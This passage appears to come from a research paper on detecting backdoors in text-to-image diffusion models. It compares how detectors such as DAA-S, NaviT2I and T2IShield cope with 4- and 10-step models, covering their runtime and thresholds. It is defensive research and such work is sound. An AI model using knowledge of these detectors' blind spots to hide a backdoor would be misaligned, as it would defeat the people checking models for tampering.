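(For the 4-step picture, SET's six runs are four steps long instead of five.)

DAA-S worked about equally well in runs of 10 to 200 steps, so moderately fast models shouldn't be a problem. In a 10-step run, however, it produces a result only when the picture is more than half finished, and a 4-step run is too short to calculate its score. NaviT2I can still run on a 4-step model, but if each step takes as long as before, the check would take about 0.45 seconds on the RTX 4090, compared with 0.25 seconds to generate the picture. T2IShield would still add almost nothing to the running time, but its threshold comes from attention maps averaged over 50 steps, so a defender would have to set a new one.
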